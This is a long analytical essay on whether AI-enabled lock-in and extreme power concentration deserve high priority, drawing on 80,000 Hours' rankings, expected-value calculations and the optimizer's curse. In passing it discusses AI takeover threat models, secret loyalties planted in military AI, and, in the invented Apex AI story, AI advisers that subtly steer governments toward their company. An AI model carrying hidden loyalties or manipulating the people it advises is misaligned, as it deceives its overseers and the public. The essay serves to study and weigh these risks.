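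Another approach is to help ordinary people defend themselves. Vitalik Buterin, a technologist, advocates speeding up technologies that favour defenders, which he calls defensive accelerationism. Clare mentions encryption, tools for spotting manipulation and protective equipment against biological weapons. He is unsure how well this would work, since encryption protects criminals as well as dissidents, and a dictator could use good computer security to keep other countries from disrupting a dangerous AI project. Hadshar would also like AI tools that help people reason and coordinate, because a public that relies on biased AI advisers might not notice that it was losing power.

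### Postponing decisions and letting them expire

Some decisions, such as how to divide up the stars, would be hard to reverse even if people made them fairly. If later generations are likely to know more, it may be better to leave these decisions to them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does this to some extent, because it forbids countries to claim territory in space but leaves open how people should eventually share it. No country has annexed the Moon since then, but none has had much to gain from doing so, so their restraint is only weak evidence that the ban would hold once AI made space profitable.

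Delay is only worthwhile if the agreement to wait is likely to last. Suppose people have a 60% chance of dividing space well now and would have a 70% chance in twenty years, but there is a 5% chance each decade that someone breaks the agreement and takes everything. The chance of a good division after waiting is then 0.95 × 0.95 × 70%, or about 63%, so waiting is slightly better. If the chance of a breach is 10% per decade, the figure falls to about 57%, and deciding now is better. Better ways of detecting a breach could do as much good as the delay itself.

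The most drastic delay would be to postpone superintelligent AI until people had worked out how to stop a small group from controlling its power. Hadshar does not include this among her interventions. Postponement would delay every route to lock-in that depends on superintelligence, but governments would have to find and stop secret projects, and the agency that did so would itself hold a good deal of power.

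If a treaty has an expiry clause, its supporters must gather enough support to renew it, whereas otherwise its opponents would have to gather enough support to end it. If a global security body had to renew its mandate every twenty years, and each renewal had a 90% chance of success, the body would last 200 years on average and have less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand. In the Strong World Government example, the government would be worth having if an expiry clause cut the chance of permanence below one in five.

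These figures assume that holding power does not make renewal easier, which is doubtful. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. They may well have been right, but the clause did not keep the treaty temporary. A body that controlled the world's strongest army could also ignore the expiry date of its mandate. Building the date into the AI systems that enforce the treaty might prevent this, because they would stop taking the body's orders unless its members had renewed the mandate. Nobody has shown that this would work, and it would require the same reliable, tamper-resistant AI that makes lock-in possible.

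### How far anyone can steer

Clare admits that influencing the rise and fall of totalitarian regimes seems extremely difficult. Most people cannot affect the wars, revolts and deaths of dictators that have ended such regimes. The economic pressures may be just as hard to change. If machines do most of the work, governments will depend less on their citizens for taxes and labour, regardless of what campaigners say. If one developer gains an enormous lead, that developer may largely decide what happens next.

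On the other hand, a small number of people will make some of the most important early decisions. 80,000 Hours thinks that fewer than 10,000 researchers work on the most advanced AI, at a small number of companies. Persuading these companies to make their models refuse to help with coups would affect most of the systems that a plotter might want. This is much easier than changing the politics of a great power, and it could matter for a long time if the first models help to train their successors.

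However, if a small campaign can change a decision, the next campaign can often change it back. A company may adopt a rule against coups this year and drop it under a new chief executive. For a campaign to have lasting effects, the decision has to be open to influence now and hard to reverse later. A constitutional amendment is hard to reverse, but partly because it is hard to pass. The most promising opportunities are probably decisions that are about to become fixed, such as the command structure of the first largely automated army or the founding rules of a new international institution. These decisions are hard to identify in advance, and people may see the opportunity only after it has passed.

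Hadshar says it is hard to judge how solvable the problem is because so few people have tried anything, but we can calculate what a newcomer would achieve under different assumptions. If forty people work on AI-enabled power concentration and doubling their effort would solve 1% of the problem, one more person would solve 0.025% of it. If doubling the 1,000 people on alignment would also solve 1% of that problem, a newcomer there would solve 0.001%, or one twenty-fifth as much. Power concentration would lose this advantage if doubling the work on it solved only 0.04% of the problem. Nobody knows enough to rule that out, although the list of untried ideas makes it seem too pessimistic.

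### Would other countries resist anyway?

Volunteers may be unnecessary because almost everyone already has strong reasons to resist lock-in. A permanent totalitarian superpower would be bad for every other country, and Hadshar points out that most of today's powerful people would also lose if a small group took control of everything. Clare notes that attempts to conquer large territories have been very rare for almost fifty years, although Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that they have not ended.

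The argument is strongest for a regime that tries to conquer the world. A regime that only wants to entrench itself at home threatens its neighbours much less, and they may decide interfering would violate its sovereignty or cost too much. Autocracies also often help each other. Nazi Germany, fascist Italy and imperial Japan were allies, and Russia, China, Iran and North Korea have cooperated in recent years. Autocratic countries produce perhaps 20% to 25% of world output. If a coalition of them kept that share, and advanced weapons made territory easy to defend, they could control a fifth or more of the future without defeating the democracies.

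This objection affects which kind of lock-in we should expect more than it affects the chance of world domination. Someone can agree that the rest of the world would probably defeat a would-be world ruler and still think it quite likely that one large region becomes a permanent tyranny. On a total utilitarian view, a permanent tyranny that controlled a fifth of humanity's future would be a fifth as bad as one that controlled all of it, so the regional tyranny would matter more overall if it were more than five times as likely.

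Countries that want to resist may also be unable to. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had strong reasons to resist, but American precision weapons and computing power overwhelmed it. A large enough lead in AI could overwhelm the leader's rivals in the same way. Countries may also leave the burden of resistance to each other, or fail to notice the danger until it is too late. Hadshar thinks people may lose the ability to understand events and act in their own interests if AI progress is very fast and plotters hide what they are doing.

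If other countries would resist once they saw the danger, a small group could do the most good by helping them see it early. For example, researchers who persuaded NATO's members to spend 0.01% of their budgets on protecting military AI from hidden loyalties would redirect $120 million a year, thirty times the size of the only public grant round Hadshar knew of. Because governments might resist, additional work would probably achieve less if it duplicates what they will do anyway, but more if it helps them learn what to look for.

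### When protection against one risk increases another

Some measures that reduce other risks would make lock-in easier. Caplan worries that fear of climate change, pandemics and AI could lead governments to adopt policies that are especially vulnerable to totalitarians, such as widespread surveillance. Governments could probably also use a system that finds everyone building a biological weapon to find everyone organising a protest.

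Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explains why people might accept such a system anyway. If technological development were bound at some point to produce an invention that could destroy civilisation, avoiding catastrophe might require preventive policing and global governance. 80,000 Hours thinks Bostrom is only describing what might be necessary if the world were that fragile, and that some readers are mistaken to think he is recommending a global surveillance state. The case for risking a permanent police state gets weaker the better we think humanity could cope with new weapons by other means.

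Centralising AI development involves a similar trade-off. With no competitors, a single developer would have less reason to neglect safety, which might reduce the risk of AI takeover. Centralisation could also keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and if one country held all the power, great powers could no longer go to war. But the world would first have to survive the struggle to become that single developer, which Hadshar notes could make everyone more willing to take risks and attack their rivals.

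Spreading AI more widely has the opposite effects. Suppose each holder of a dangerous system has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe with it. A single holder also has a 5% chance of locking in its rule, and this chance is inversely proportional to the number of holders. If both outcomes are equally bad, the total risk is as follows.

| Number of holders | Chance of lock-in | Chance of catastrophic misuse | Total |
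|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 7 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 5.0% |

With these invented numbers, a handful of holders is much safer than either a monopoly or general release. This supports Hadshar's suggestion of sharing dangerous systems with several trusted parties and safe ones with everybody. If safeguards cut each holder's chance of misuse by a factor of ten, the best number of holders would rise from about seven to about 22. Work on preventing misuse can therefore also reduce the risk of lock-in by making it safer to share dangerous systems.

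Some interventions involve little or no trade-off. Alignment audits make it harder to plant a secret loyalty in an AI system, and help expose systems that have developed goals of their own. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that preventing coups would also reduce the risk of AI takeover, because anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems to seize power and could not easily use other people to control them at the same time. Misaligned systems could then keep the power for themselves. The argument is plausible, though a coup might also stop a reckless race that would have ended in an AI takeover anyway.

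Work against power concentration can also increase the risk it is meant to reduce. Research on how a small group might seize power could give such a group ideas, and warnings that everyone is trying to seize power could persuade some people to try first. Stronger government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a company to seize power but might make it easier for officials. Hadshar therefore prefers work that plotters would find hard to exploit, such as audits and transparency rules, over detailed studies of how a coup could succeed. She advises people to work on something else if they lack good judgement about these dangers and have nobody to give them good feedback.

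## Where published priority lists place lock-in

In June 2026, "extreme power concentration" was second on 80,000 Hours' list of pressing problems. It is the closest entry to lock-in, which the list does not include by name. Two years earlier, the nearest equivalent was one of several speculative concerns well below the top. 80,000 Hours has explained many of the changes to its list since first publishing one in 2014, so this rise is probably the best documented case of a risk like lock-in gaining priority.

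### From emerging challenge to second place

Benjamin Hilton wrote 80,000 Hours' first profile of stable totalitarianism in September 2022. Like Caplan, he worried mainly about a world government and technologies such as lie detection, which could help a regime remove officials who did not truly believe in it. He thought the risk was much lower than Caplan's 5% because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not be perpetual. This is a little unfair to Caplan, because his figure is for a regime that lasts a thousand years, not forever.

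Clare's profile replaced Hilton's in 2024. *Stable totalitarianism*, the forum post that announced the new profile, calls the problem an "emerging challenge", meaning that it might be extremely pressing but its nature is unclear and its solutions are undeveloped. 80,000 Hours said the only reason to doubt that stable totalitarianism was among the world's most important problems was that it seemed less likely than some other catastrophes.

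In June 2025, 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list. It wrote the new profile to replace the framing of stable totalitarianism, which it said covered similar ground. The profile was updated that December and is now titled "Extreme power concentration". The title may be partly tactical, since 80,000 Hours advises people in the field to use less adversarial language, noting, for example, that "power grabs" sounds more provocative than "power concentration".

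| Date | Entry | Position |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Stable totalitarianism (Hilton) | "Sometimes recommended" |
| August 2024 | Stable totalitarianism (Clare) | "Sometimes recommended", as an emerging challenge |
| June 2025 | AI-enabled power grabs | Near the top |
| June 2026 | Extreme power concentration | Second of seven core problems, after power-seeking AI |
| August 2026 | AI-enabled concentration of power | "Nearly tied" with loss of control of AI and engineered pandemics |

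The last row comes from the 80,000 Hours career guide, which still ranks loss of control first and pandemics third. Great power conflict, which now includes nuclear war, comes next, and climate change is further down.

"Nearly tied" is less precise than it sounds. On the organisation's old numerical scale, even a thirtyfold difference could count as close. The organisation has since stopped publishing scores, so outsiders can't tell how large a gap it would still describe as "nearly tied".

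### What moved it up

80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* gives neglect as one of the main reasons for the new entry. Because so few people work on AI-enabled power grabs, the organisation thought this problem might be even more important for people to consider than AI takeover.

Neglect helps explain why the entry ranks so high, but not why it rose, since the field had, if anything, become slightly less neglected. When 80,000 Hours rated stable totalitarianism "sometimes recommended", it knew of nobody working on the problem full time. By the time it gave power concentration its highest rating, a few dozen people were working on that.

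Shorter timelines for AI explain more. The organisation decided in April 2025 to focus on helping the transition to AGI go well, and it thought AGI could arrive by 2030. If powerful AI is a few years away, a dictator could get the necessary tools sooner, and there is less time to prepare. But shorter timelines also make AI takeover, which was already at the top, more urgent. They can therefore explain why power concentration overtook nuclear war, but not why it nearly caught up with takeover. They also would not have been enough on Clare's figures, since even certainty that the technology will arrive this century would only multiply his estimate by four.

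As a result of its April 2025 decision, 80,000 Hours also no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI, and it warns that its views on them may become out of date. Its judgement that power concentration is more pressing than climate change therefore compares a problem it still studies with one it has largely stopped studying.

The most important change was probably the broader definition of the event. Clare's definition required a totalitarian regime that was entrenched for many millennia. The new entry covers a wide range of cases in which a small group gains dangerous amounts of control, even if the result is not totalitarian in the usual sense. A company that controlled a government through lobbying and biased AI advisers would count, even if it had no secret police and no plan to rule forever. Low probability was the only stated reason for not ranking stable totalitarianism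 at the top, and the new entry removed that reason by including more ways for the event to happen.

A more broadly defined event is more likely, but it is less harmful on average because it includes regimes that soon collapse. The change in ranking therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone at 80,000 Hours now thinks a permanent dictatorship is more likely than Clare thought it was.

### How much of the entry concerns lock-in

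Hadshar illustrates power concentration with a story about an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029 its AI becomes as good at AI research as human scientists. Fearing China, the US government puts all American AI development under a nine-seat council, with three seats for Apex. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president tries to stop Apex from merging with a rival, the council's AI systems, which subtly favour Apex, predict economic collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the two companies' executives are powerful enough to seize control of the council, but they don't need to, because their AI systems already steer every major decision.

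Nothing in the story makes this arrangement permanent. The executives could quarrel or lose their technological lead, and they will presumably die. Later in the profile, 80,000 Hours argues for permanence with the familiar points about automated armies and AI that preserves a dead leader's values. It adds that even a regime with rivals might threaten them into a promise, made binding by AI, to recognise it for ever. The profile concludes that extreme power concentration would "probably be hard to reverse", which is a weaker claim than saying it would be extremely unlikely ever to end.

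Whether the weaker claim is enough depends on whose interests count. Suppose extreme power concentration has a 10% probability, and one case in twenty becomes permanent. If temporary regimes last fifty years and permanent ones last a million, temporary regimes account for about 5 expected years of bad rule (9.5% of 50) and permanent ones for 5,000 (0.5% of a million). Someone who cares equally about all future generations should therefore base nearly her whole assessment on the permanent regimes.

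Someone who cares only about people alive now, and expects them to live another forty years, would reach the opposite conclusion. For her, a permanent regime is no worse than one that lasts fifty years, so 95% of the expected harm comes from temporary regimes. She could rank power concentration near the top without believing lock-in is possible. 80,000 Hours cares about future generations and mentions the danger of locking in values or power structures as one reason for its ranking. Its ranking of power concentration therefore depends heavily on how likely that concentration is to become permanent, but its profile gives no figure for this.

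Permanence might also change how badly a regime treats people. One argument, which Hadshar mentions but doesn't find very convincing, is that autocrats repress people largely to stay in power, so rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to censor or torture anyone. If so, temporary regimes could be crueller while they last. But permanent rulers could still be spiteful or fanatical, and a milder regime that lasted a million years could still do far more total harm.

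Other kinds of lock-in come under other entries on the list. A permanent takeover by AI systems comes under power-seeking AI, and a lasting division of the stars comes under space governance. Space governance and gradual disempowerment, which has its own entry, are both "emerging priorities", below the core problems. Lock-in could therefore be placed first, second or outside the core problems, depending on the kind, and 80,000 Hours gives no rank for lock-in as a whole. Separating the kinds is sensible for career advice, since a person who audits AI models needs different skills from one who negotiates space treaties.

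### The organisation's own doubts

When 80,000 Hours added power grabs to its list, it said it was unsure how likely or severe they would be. It thought the problem might prove less pressing after more people had studied it, and that power grabs might not be a big additional problem if people adequately addressed the others on the list.

The last doubt is hard to assess because the other problems are so different. Reducing the chance of war between great powers would give governments one less reason to rush autonomous weapons into service. Some work against AI takeover, such as alignment audits, would also help. But solving alignment alone would not be enough, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges in its career guide. The doubt is therefore reasonable only if "adequately addressed" includes controlling whom AI systems obey, which is what much of the work on power concentration tries to do.

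Hadshar also considers that power might stay distributed without special effort. Automating AI research might speed up progress only slightly, so that no developer gains a lasting lead, or competition might give ordinary customers access to nearly the best systems. She thinks concentration of power is far from certain but likely enough to be very concerning.

80,000 Hours labels the depth of her profile "exploratory", as it did Hilton's. The rating rose from "sometimes recommended" to "highest priority" while the organisation still considered its research preliminary, so it could easily change again. The higher rating may still be reasonable, since a problem can deserve attention before anyone understands it well. The organisation also says it is "pretty sure" that the order of its list is wrong in at least some ways.

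### Other lists and positions

Forethought sets priorities another way, with a category of "grand challenges" for problems that meet a threshold of 0.1% of the future's expected value. 80,000 Hours, which credits MacAskill with the term, applies it to governing an expansion into space and regulating newly invented weapons of mass destruction. The threshold determines which problems qualify but does not rank them.

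Whether lock-in passes this test depends on its probability and on how much people can do about it. Suppose a permanent tyranny would destroy all the value of the future. At Clare's current probability estimate of about 0.3%, it would count as a grand challenge only if our decisions could remove at least a third of the risk. At his original estimate of 1 in 30,000, it would fail even if we could remove the risk entirely. A milder lock-in that destroyed 5% of the future's value would pass if we could change its probability by two percentage points.

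Formation Research, a small nonprofit, treats lock-in as a neglected field of its own. It is interested in features of human culture that become stable for a long time, especially if they are harmful, oppressive and widespread, whether people or AI systems are responsible. This approach has the advantage of covering cases that 80,000 Hours divides among several entries, and the same research on how AI systems keep their goals could apply to many of them. But the organisation sets no minimum for "a long time" and gives North Korea since 1948 as an example. By a definition that broad, lock-in has already happened many times, so we would learn little about permanent regimes from an estimate of its probability. A separate field could also cover the same futures as work on AI takeover.

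Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda on AI governance listed "robust totalitarianism" as one of four sources of catastrophic risk from AI, according to 80,000 Hours. Some public statements have given lock-in less prominence. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority and compared it with pandemics and nuclear war, but did not mention permanent dictatorship. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which aims to represent the scientific consensus, highlights loss of control as well as AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, 80,000 Hours notes. Loss of control could lead to AI-led lock-in, but not human-led lock-in.

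Some people think AI takeover is a far larger danger than human-led lock-in. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers cannot make superintelligent AI safe with anything like current methods. If they are right, a would-be dictator who built such a system would lose control of it too, so human-led lock-in would hardly be worth preparing for. A dictator might still entrench herself with weaker systems first. But Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the development of superintelligent AI altogether, which would also delay many routes to dictatorship, so the disagreement about ranking may matter less in practice than it seems.

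Tom Davidson, by contrast, argues in an essay that human takeover might be worse than AI takeover. Hadshar expects many scenarios to involve both humans and AI systems gaining power, and finds it "not immediately obvious" that either kind of takeover is much worse than the other.

People who agree that the danger comes from human rulers may still rank it differently. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus praised Clare's profile but put the risk considerably higher than 1 in 30,000, though he admitted he hadn't thought much about the number. He was also estimating the risk of a broader event, in which a totalitarian regime controls a non-trivial fraction of humanity's future rather than the whole world indefinitely.

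Several of these positions are not independent. MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours and later established Forethought. 80,000 Hours names Forethought and Coefficient Giving among the groups whose research and advice it mainly uses for its list, and Coefficient Giving has also been 80,000 Hours' largest funder. If 80,000 Hours and Forethought both give lock-in a high priority, that should count as less than two separate pieces of evidence. They may agree because the arguments are good, but they have also read the same arguments and discussed them with the same people.

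### Whose values, and whose judgement

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise the study of existential risk for relying on what they call a techno-utopian approach, which combines total utilitarianism, a strong concern for the very long term, and the hope that technology will transform humanity. They point out that few people share this outlook and object to a small, unrepresentative group deciding for everyone else which risks matter. They would like researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes might happen from the ethics of extinction, and they want decisions about risk to be more democratic.

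The criticism applies more strongly to lock-in than to most other threats. People with very different values can agree that a pandemic that killed everyone would be terrible, but they are less likely to agree on whether a stable, prosperous and devout society that never changed would be a catastrophe, and some would call it a success. Ranking lock-in requires a view about what civilisation should be free to become. A partial solution is to concentrate on cruel and unaccountable regimes, which nearly everyone would reject, and leave milder cases for a wider public to judge. Cremer and Kemp's demand for democratic decisions is also a reason to worry about lock-in, since a permanent ruler would take those decisions away from everyone else.

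Other critics object that they can't see how the rankings are made. Arden Koehler, the website director of 80,000 Hours, explains the process in an EA Forum thread, *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*. She surveys staff and outside advisers but does not publish their answers. Starting from the previous list, she makes the final decision herself, without a vote or formula, and accepts that her own views probably have an outsized influence. At the time, the organisation had only two research staff.

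One reader noticed that the six advisers named on the website all had close connections to effective altruism and longtermism. Koehler replied that many others give advice without being listed there. She said the organisation struggled to find more specialists mainly because it did not know enough credible ones with time to help, not because their values differed.

She also defended the absence of numbers. The scores in earlier lists made the ranking look more precise than it was, and the calculations behind them had not really determined the staff's views. This is a good reason not to treat a score as decisive, but a ranking without numbers is harder to dispute. When Clare published his three steps, readers could object to a particular percentage, and he changed his estimate. Hadshar's profile gives no overall probability of power concentration, so a reader who thinks it ranks too high cannot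 tell which assumption to dispute.

Another suggestion in the thread was to publish separate rankings for different goals, such as improving welfare over the next few decades, reducing the risk of global catastrophe, and reducing the risk of extinction this century. This would let readers with different values use the same research. Lock-in would need its own ranking, though, because a permanent dictatorship might kill few people and even make its subjects richer. The closest goal on the suggested list was "improving positive values", which its proposer considered too vague to rank.

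### The objection from present harms

Many people think concern about a hypothetical dictator draws attention and money away from people who are suffering now. Hadshar acknowledges that power is already badly distributed. Over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. Governments also already use AI for surveillance, which doesn't require AGI.

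80,000 Hours acknowledges that its ranking depends on its views about AGI, existential risk and future generations. Without those views, factory farming and global health would rank higher, and global health might come first if animals did not matter morally. But the organisation thinks AI and pandemics could still be the top priorities for the sake of people alive today if AGI is likely to arrive by 2030 and transform society.

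This reply works better for threats that kill people than for lock-in. Reducing the chance of everyone's death by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives in expectation, without counting future generations. A dictatorship might leave most people alive, so its harm to them is harder to measure. If it were as bad for each of 8 billion people as losing a tenth of a life, preventing it would do as much good as saving 800 million lives. 80,000 Hours cites the charity evaluator GiveWell for the claim that some charities can save a child's life for about $3,000. At that price, the $4 million for the grant programme on power concentration could have saved about 1,300 children instead. To do as much good for people alive today, the programme would have to reduce the chance of such a dictatorship by about 1.7 in a million.

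Nobody can check whether the grants had even this small effect, whereas a health charity can run trials and count deaths. People who prefer the health charity may care about the future but distrust estimates that nobody can test. 80,000 Hours says its openness to such uncertain work is one of the most controversial parts of its approach.

Reducing present harms and preventing lock-in don't always compete. Limits on police surveillance protect dissidents now and would make it harder for a future ruler to find her opponents. Protecting whistleblowers at AI companies could help expose ordinary abuses as well as a plot to seize power. Someone who puts present harms first could support both measures without accepting any claim about the next million years, although she would have little reason to fund research on whether an AGI's goals stay fixed after its ruler dies.

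## How uncertainty about the probability changes the ranking

In the earlier example of two invented threats, A had a 3% probability and 1,000 people working on it, while B had a 0.3% probability and 30 people. A newcomer did about 3.3 times as much good on B. B's 0.3% is close to Clare's current estimate for stable totalitarianism, but he originally put that risk at 1 in 30,000. If B had that probability, a newcomer would do far more good on A.

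### Where the two threats tie

Since the example gives both threats the same solvability and loss, a newcomer's effect is proportional to the threat's probability divided by the number of people already working on it. For A, that is 3% ÷ 1,000, or 0.003%. A newcomer has the same effect on B if B's probability is 30 × 0.003%, or 0.09%.

| B's probability | Reduction from one more person on B | Reduction from one more person on A | More pressing |
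|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30,000 (Clare's original estimate) | 0.1 in a million | 3 in a million | A, by a factor of 27 |
| 0.09% | 3 in a million | 3 in a million | Tie |
| 0.3% (his current estimate) | 10 in a million | 3 in a million | B, by a factor of 3.3 |
| 1.25% (the same, if the technology is certain to arrive) | 42 in a million | 3 in a million | B, by a factor of 14 |

Someone who took B's probability from Clare would therefore have switched from A to B when Clare revised his estimate. A leads by 2.9 points in the first row and B leads by one point in the third, and both are still close calls on 80,000 Hours' scale.

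The probability at which B ties with A also depends on the other inputs. If twice as many people already work on B, that probability rises to 0.18%. If B would be twice as bad as A, it falls to 0.045%. So whether lock-in is likely enough to be a priority depends on how many people work on it and how bad it would be.

### Why expected value uses the mean

If you find Clare's two estimates equally credible, your overall probability of lock-in should be their mean, about 0.15%. Among 60,000 civilisations like ours, half with a 1 in 30,000 chance of lock-in and half with a 0.3% chance, we should expect one lock-in in the first half and 90 in the second, or 91 in total.

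The mean of the two estimates puts B first, and B ties with A if the higher estimate gets just 29% of the weight. Using 0.03% instead, which is about ten times higher than one estimate and ten times lower than the other, would put A first and predict only 19 lock-ins.

The same reasoning applies when the probability could lie anywhere in a range. Suppose our median estimate is 0.3% and we are 90% confident that the right figure is between 0.03% and 3%. If the logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve, the probability has a lognormal distribution. On a bell curve, 5% of cases lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is:

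σ = ln(10) ÷ 1.645 = 1.40

The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2):

mean = 0.3% × e^0.98 = 0.3% × 2.66 = 0.8%

The mean is higher than the median because the top of the range is 2.7 percentage points above the median, while the bottom is only 0.27 points below it. About 40% of the mean comes from the 5% chance that the right figure is above 3%. The right figure has about a three in four chance of being below the mean.

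A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, but a probability cannot exceed 100%. This hardly matters for the range above. With much wider ranges, we have to count every value above 100% as 100%, or the result becomes absurd.

| 90% range around a median of 0.3% | Mean without a cap | Mean with a cap at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.03% to 3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.003% to 30% | 15% | 5.4% |
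| 0.0003% to "300%" | 2,000% | 13% |

Even with the cap, someone can raise the mean from 0.4% to 13% just by claiming to be less sure. A very wide range may be honest, but we should ask whether the person giving it believes there is a fair chance that the probability of lock-in is above 50%.

We also have to treat both threats alike, because comparing B's mean with A's median would give B an unfair advantage. If A's 3% is a median with the same relative uncertainty as B's, its mean is about 7.5% after the cap, and B's lead only grows from 3.3-fold to 3.5-fold. Better-studied threats can be very uncertain too. Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* cites a study that put the risk of extinction from biotechnology over the next century between 0.00016% and 2%.

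Using the mean probability is correct only if the probability is unrelated to how much people can do to reduce it. Lock-in may be likely mainly in worlds where one developer has such a large lead that campaigners are powerless. Suppose doubling the effort on B would solve 2% of the problem if B's probability is 0.3%, and 10% if B's probability is 1 in 30,000. If the two cases are equally likely, a newcomer reduces B's probability by only about one in a million on average, a third of the reduction she would achieve by working on A.

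### How errors multiply

Clare gets 0.3% by multiplying three uncertain estimates, 25%, 25% and 5%. 80,000 Hours says the 5% could be "much higher or lower". Suppose we are 90% confident that each estimate is right to within a factor of three. The result would be 8.4% if all three were too low by that factor, and 0.012% if all three were too high by it.

Independent errors rarely all go the same way. The standard deviations of their logarithms combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

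σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃²)

Three errors of a factor of three therefore combine into an error of a factor of 6.7, not 27, so the 90% range is about 0.05% to 2.1%. With ten such steps, the factor would be 32. B ties with A at 0.09%, which is inside the range even with three steps. If Clare's errors share a cause, such as misjudging how powerful AI will be, the range is wider.

The case for multiplying by 2.66 to allow for uncertainty also depends on whether Clare's percentages for the three steps are means or medians. If they are means and the steps are independent, their product is already the mean, and multiplying it by 2.66 would count the uncertainty twice. If they are medians, the product is closer to a median and the adjustment is reasonable.

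*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how far the mean and median can differ, with an example about alien civilisations. If nine factors are each 0.1, their product is one in a billion. If each could instead be anything between 0 and 0.2, the mean product is still one in a billion, but half the time the product is below about one in 11 billion. So a sceptic who says the chance of lock-in is probably far below 0.3% may not be disagreeing with someone who uses 0.3% as a mean.

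### Uncertainties that cancel

Some uncertainties affect two threats equally and so don't change their order. Suppose A is AI takeover and B is digital lock-in, and each can only happen if AGI arrives this century. If it does, takeover has a 6% probability and lock-in 0.6%. A third threat, an engineered pandemic, has a 1% probability whether or not AGI arrives, 200 people working on it, and the same solvability as the other two. The table shows how much one more person working on each threat would reduce its risk, in millionths.

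| Chance of AGI this century | AI takeover | Digital lock-in | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 4 | 5 |
| 50% | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.4 | 18 | 5 |

Lock-in is always 3.3 times as pressing as takeover, but the pandemic goes from first to last. Debates about when AGI will arrive therefore matter for choosing between lock-in and pandemics, but mostly don't for choosing between the two AI risks.

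Published estimates fit this pattern fairly well, although the cancellation is not exact. Assuming that the technology arrives multiplies Clare's figure by 4 and the tournament superforecasters' figure for extinction from AI by 4.4, but the AI experts' figure by only 3.

Uncertainty about whether alignment will succeed affects the ranking, because success makes AI takeover less likely and can make human-led lock-in more likely. Uncertainty about how many people could live in the future doesn't affect the ranking of threats that would destroy the same future, because it changes the stakes of each by the same proportion, but it matters a great deal when comparing any of them with a health charity. Uncertainty about how long a lock-in would last affects how it ranks against extinction, because a tyranny, unlike extinction, may end.

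### The optimizer's curse

When we choose the option with the highest estimated value, it tends to do worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is likely to be one that erred upward. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose three projects all achieve nothing, and our estimates of them have random errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85. With thirty projects, the highest will average about two.

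The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulates a charity evaluator choosing among thirty projects. The projects' true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives saved, and the errors in the evaluator's estimates have a standard deviation of 50. The evaluator overestimates the best-looking project by about 25%, but that project is the best one more often than not.

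Results are much worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. In another simulation, titotal makes half of the projects speculative, with errors four times as large but the same spread of true effects as the others. A speculative project ranks first 93% of the time, and it is usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative projects would save nearly twice as many lives.

This is a serious problem for anyone who ranks lock-in highly, because estimates for lock-in are probably among the least reliable on any list. It also seems to contradict the lognormal calculation, in which greater uncertainty made B look more important, but that calculation assumed the range already represented everything we believe about the probability. If the 0.3% comes from only one rough calculation, we should adjust it towards what we would have expected without that calculation before taking a mean.

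Smith and Winkler's correction does this with a weighted average:

corrected value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior guess

α = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

In titotal's model, α is the weight given to an estimate relative to the prior guess. It is 0.8 for reliable estimates and 0.2 for speculative ones. With a prior guess of zero, an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 if it is reliable and 50 if it is speculative. An evaluator who uses these corrected estimates correctly chooses between the best-looking reliable project and the best-looking speculative one about 75% of the time.

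We apply the same weights to our two threats, treating A's estimate as reliable and B's as speculative. If our prior guess is that a newcomer achieves nothing, A's estimate falls from 3 in a million to 2.4 and B's falls from 10 to 2, so A moves into first place. If our prior guess is one in a million, A's estimate falls to 2.6 and B's to 2.8, so B stays ahead. The ranking therefore depends on a prior guess that nobody can check to within one in a million.

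One reply is that the curse leads to disappointment, not to bad decisions. In *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman says the problem is that we overestimate what we will get. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, likewise expects uncorrected estimates to do well at identifying the best treatment. The reply is good when the options are about equally uncertain, as in titotal's first simulation. It does not help much when we compare lock-in with a threat that people understand far better.

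The optimizer's curse is also weaker when the options differ a lot. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulation results still shows less disappointment as the true values move further apart. Shared errors weaken the curse too, as titotal notes, because an error that raises two estimates equally doesn't change which is higher. We should therefore worry less about the curse when comparing lock-in with AI takeover, since both estimates depend on many of the same assumptions about AI.

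Evaluators often rely on extra scrutiny to limit the optimizer's curse, the tendency for top-ranked options to be overestimated. GiveWell, for example, doesn't correct for the curse explicitly, but it multiplies the effect found in an influential deworming study by 0.13 because the evidence is thin. Researchers can't run trials on permanent dictatorships, so scrutiny will remove fewer errors from estimates of lock-in. Ranking risks by gut feeling instead of numbers still favors the ones the ranker overestimates, and titotal expects gut feelings to contain larger errors.

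### Tarsney's challenge

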